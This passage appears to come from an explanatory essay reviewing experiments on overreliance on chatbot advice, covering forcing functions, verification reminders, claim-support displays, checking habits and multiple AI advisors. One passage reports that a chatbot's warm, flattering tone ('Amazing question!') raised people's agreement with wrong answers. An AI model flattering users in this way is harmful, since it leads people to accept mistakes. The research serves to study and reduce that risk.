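If the man buying tiles writes down his own estimate of 100 before he sees the chatbot's 160, the difference may prompt him to measure the wall again. But people favour their own first estimates, so he may stick to 100 even when the chatbot is right. Designers call writing down an estimate first a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick judgment to make people think. The idea comes partly from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

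Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with a simulated AI, before chatbots were common. The 199 people in the analysis looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. In the three forcing designs, people had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to see it. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once. The AI identified the right ingredient in three quarters of the questions.

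| Design | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing step | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points but barely changed overall accuracy. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people's accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. That loss largely offset the 19-point gain on questions where the AI was wrong, because it applied to three times as many questions.

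If an AI is right with probability p, and these effects stay the same, a forcing step raises accuracy when

19 × (1 − p) > 5 × p

which is true when p is below about 79%. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, the step would lower accuracy by about 2.6 points. It would still be worthwhile if resisting a wrong answer mattered more than 2.4 times as much as accepting a right one. The 5-point loss comes from rounded averages, so these thresholds are rough.

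The forcing steps also made the system seem more complex, and they helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. Among people who enjoy it, the share of fully correct answers when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in psychiatric assessments of violence risk. They failed particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

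In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US physicians a customised version of GPT-4 and written cases based on real patients. One group could use the model from the start. The other answered first, then consulted the model and revised their answers. The second group scored 75% before consulting the model and 82% afterwards. The first group scored 85%, but the difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance.

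On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who used the model from the start scored 8.9 points higher. The model's advice was mostly good. When physicians who had answered first then consulted the model, their scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The trial did not separate right from wrong advice, so it can't show whether answering first protected physicians from the model's mistakes.

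Answering first can also distort the advice. The physicians pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had told the model to analyse the case independently, but the transcripts suggested that the physicians' answers influenced its analysis. Someone who wants an independent opinion should write down a first answer but leave it out of the prompt.

Extra effort does not guarantee better judgment either. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people do short writing tasks with six kinds of obstacle, one of which made them draft a response before the chatbot replied. All six increased workload, time and people's sense that the writing was their own. The study did not measure whether people accepted fewer mistakes.

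### Three measures compared

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three measures in an experiment with 400 people. Everyone answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, so the results show what each measure adds to answering first. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. Another group saw uncertain words highlighted. A third saw the reasoning without the conclusion and had to work out which answer it supported.

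The table shows how often people switched to the advice on two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test:

| Version of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Without the conclusion | 58% | 37% | 21 |

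Bo and colleagues divided the rate at which people accepted right advice by the rate at which they accepted wrong advice. Only the reminder raised this ratio significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62. The ratio can be misleading because it can be high even when people reject most right advice. Accepting 10% of right advice and 5% of wrong advice gives a ratio of 2, while accepting 90% and 50% gives 1.8. The reminder did not make people accept less right advice, so its result does not have this problem.

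The reminder may not work on other questions. When the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar, none of the measures significantly improved the ratio. Leaving out the conclusion reduced the share who moved at all toward bad advice from 85% to 57%, but also reduced the share who moved toward good advice from 91% to 67%. People had to do the last calculation themselves, and some apparently didn't do it. Relative to the time they took on their first answer, people who saw advice without a conclusion also spent nearly twice as long on it as people who saw the ordinary version.

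None of the measures significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers on either task. On the logic questions, only 36% of first answers were right, so many people who switched to wrong advice had already been wrong. A review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), also lists a randomised trial in which, according to its title, "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. This is another reason not to rely much on the reminder's success.

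### Letting people check

People are more likely to check an answer when checking is easier than working it out themselves. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking was easier. But people often skip even easy checks. Most people in the Theta experiment never clicked on a source, and fewer than half clicked the optional verification button that Liao and Sundar offered.

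Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a browser extension to record which websites 199 people visited while answering six factual questions. Each question came with a web search button and a chatbot's answer, which was right half the time. Eighty-two people visited websites other than AI tools for every question, and 63 visited none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit these sites.

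People visited these sites about as often when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Checking was more of a personal habit than a response to a doubtful answer. People checked more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but this belief led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

Visiting more of these websites did not predict accuracy, possibly because the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. Searching helps only if it leads to better information than the chatbot's. In the medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, people without AI answers did best, and nearly all of them had searched the web.

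Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's tone. A warm version gave the same answers as a neutral one but added emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" The odds that people agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm version. The researchers emphasise this result because the effect on right answers was not statistically significant. But the odds of agreeing with a right answer were also about 1.9 times as high, so warmth may make people more likely to agree whether the answer is right or wrong. Being able to check the answers did not remove the influence of tone.

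More detailed evidence can make people warier without changing what they do. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 NASA researchers edited AI-written drafts about Mars exploration papers. Each used an ordinary chatbot with source links for one task and the PaperTrail tool for another. The tool splits an answer into claims, matches them to evidence in the papers, and shows which claims lack support and what the answer leaves out.

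The participating researchers trusted the model less with PaperTrail than without it (3.68 versus 4.22 out of 7) and gave lower usability ratings (4.48 versus 5.05). Yet they kept about as much of the AI's text, with reliance scores of 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, where 1 means no changes. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that limited time and the effort of learning the interface discouraged editing.

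This score measures how much people edited, not whether they fixed the mistakes. Someone who corrected the only wrong number in a 20-word answer would still score 0.95. PaperTrail might have helped people make a few important corrections without changing the score much. With only 26 people, the study could also have missed a modest change in reliance.

### Showing how much of an answer has support

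Zhang and colleagues tried to make checking almost effortless. Their display shows how many of a text's claims have been verified, such as "5/5", and lists sources. They tested it in their study of fluent fabrications, in which people rated short texts from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual):

| What people saw | True texts | Fabricated texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 5.78 | 6.28 | −0.50 |
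| "Made with AI" label | 6.70 | 5.04 | 1.66 |
| Display of verified claims | 8.08 | 3.93 | 4.15 |

The display raised ratings of true texts and lowered ratings of fabricated ones, but the researchers had set its scores by hand, high for every true text and low for every fabricated one. The experiment therefore shows that people believe such a display, not that a real one would help them. The only fabricated text that people saw with the display was about matcha tea, so the topic may explain some of the difference.

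Zhang and colleagues tested the real detector separately on 200 AI answers, 41 of which were false. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.535. The curve plots the share of right answers that score above each possible cut-off against the share of wrong answers that do. For a useless detector, the two shares are equal at every cut-off, so the curve is a diagonal line with half of the square below it, giving an AUC of 0.5. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

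The flat chatbot scored 0.50 on this same measure of discrimination. The 159 right and 41 wrong answers form 6,519 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A detector with an AUC of 0.535 ranks about 3,490 of them correctly, compared with about 3,260 for a coin toss. The result is poor partly because a web search can find plenty of support for a popular misconception.

Suppose people accept 90% of answers marked "verified" and 40% of the rest. If the marks were always correct, they would accept 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. A detector that marked 57% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones as verified would also have an AUC of 0.535. People would then accept 68.5% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, so the gap would shrink from 50 percentage points to 3.5.

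### Asking several models

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested whether second opinions help. In the main study, 260 people each made 50 predictions with advice from one, three or five AIs. They predicted incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters would want to meet again. The AIs were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

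Three advisors led to more correct decisions than one did on the income task (73.7% versus 70.6%) and the dating task (68% versus 64%), but not clearly on the reoffending task. Five advisors were not significantly better than one on any task.

People were strongly influenced by agreement among the AIs. The table shows what people with three advisors did when the majority disagreed with their first answer:

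| Task | Advisors | Switched to the majority when it was right | Switched to the majority when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income | Divided | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending | Divided | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | Divided | 37% | 35% |

One dissenting AI made people much more likely to keep a right answer, but less likely to correct a wrong one. Agreement among the advisors can still be a good reason to switch answers if they tend not to make the same mistakes.

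Suppose three chatbots each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors are independent, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and all three are wrong 2.7% of the time (0.3³), so when they agree, they are right about 93% of the time (34.3/37). Now suppose that on half of the questions they all copy the same source, which is also right 70% of the time. They agree more often, but are right only about 76% of the time when they do. If they always copied that source, their shared answer would be no more reliable than one chatbot's answer.

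Real chatbots can share errors in this way because they learn from much of the same text and may find the same web pages. For example, Yazan and colleagues asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. The answer is Colombia, but a Wikipedia page ranks Venezuela higher, and several chatbots could repeat that mistake.

Yazan and colleagues suggest checking answers with other AI tools, because people who used more of them were more accurate. But people were no more accurate on the questions where they used these tools more than usual, so those who consult several AIs may just be better at finding answers. A second chatbot is most useful when it disagrees with the first, because that shows at least one is wrong and gives the user a reason to look for better evidence.

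### Costs in everyday use

A pause that seems short in an experiment can become tiresome in daily use. Someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day would wait a total of 10 extra minutes if each answer took 30 seconds longer. The detector built by Zhang and colleagues took about 17 to 26 seconds per answer, which they consider too slow for ordinary chat. Reminders take almost no time, but Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that appears under every answer.

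Few of these measures have been tested outside short online studies. Bo and colleagues cite a classroom study in which reminders reduced students' reliance on incorrect advice from a language model. The physicians and NASA researchers did realistic tasks, but the physicians had an hour and the NASA researchers had about 20 minutes per task. None of these experiments followed people for weeks of ordinary work, when they could get used to a pause, work around it or switch to a chatbot without one.

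A chatbot could reduce these drawbacks by asking users for their own answer first only when a mistake would have serious consequences. It might do this before the woman with the contract decides to leave, but not when someone asks for a synonym. The experiments applied their measures to every question, so they can't show whether people would take the measures more seriously if they were used only occasionally.
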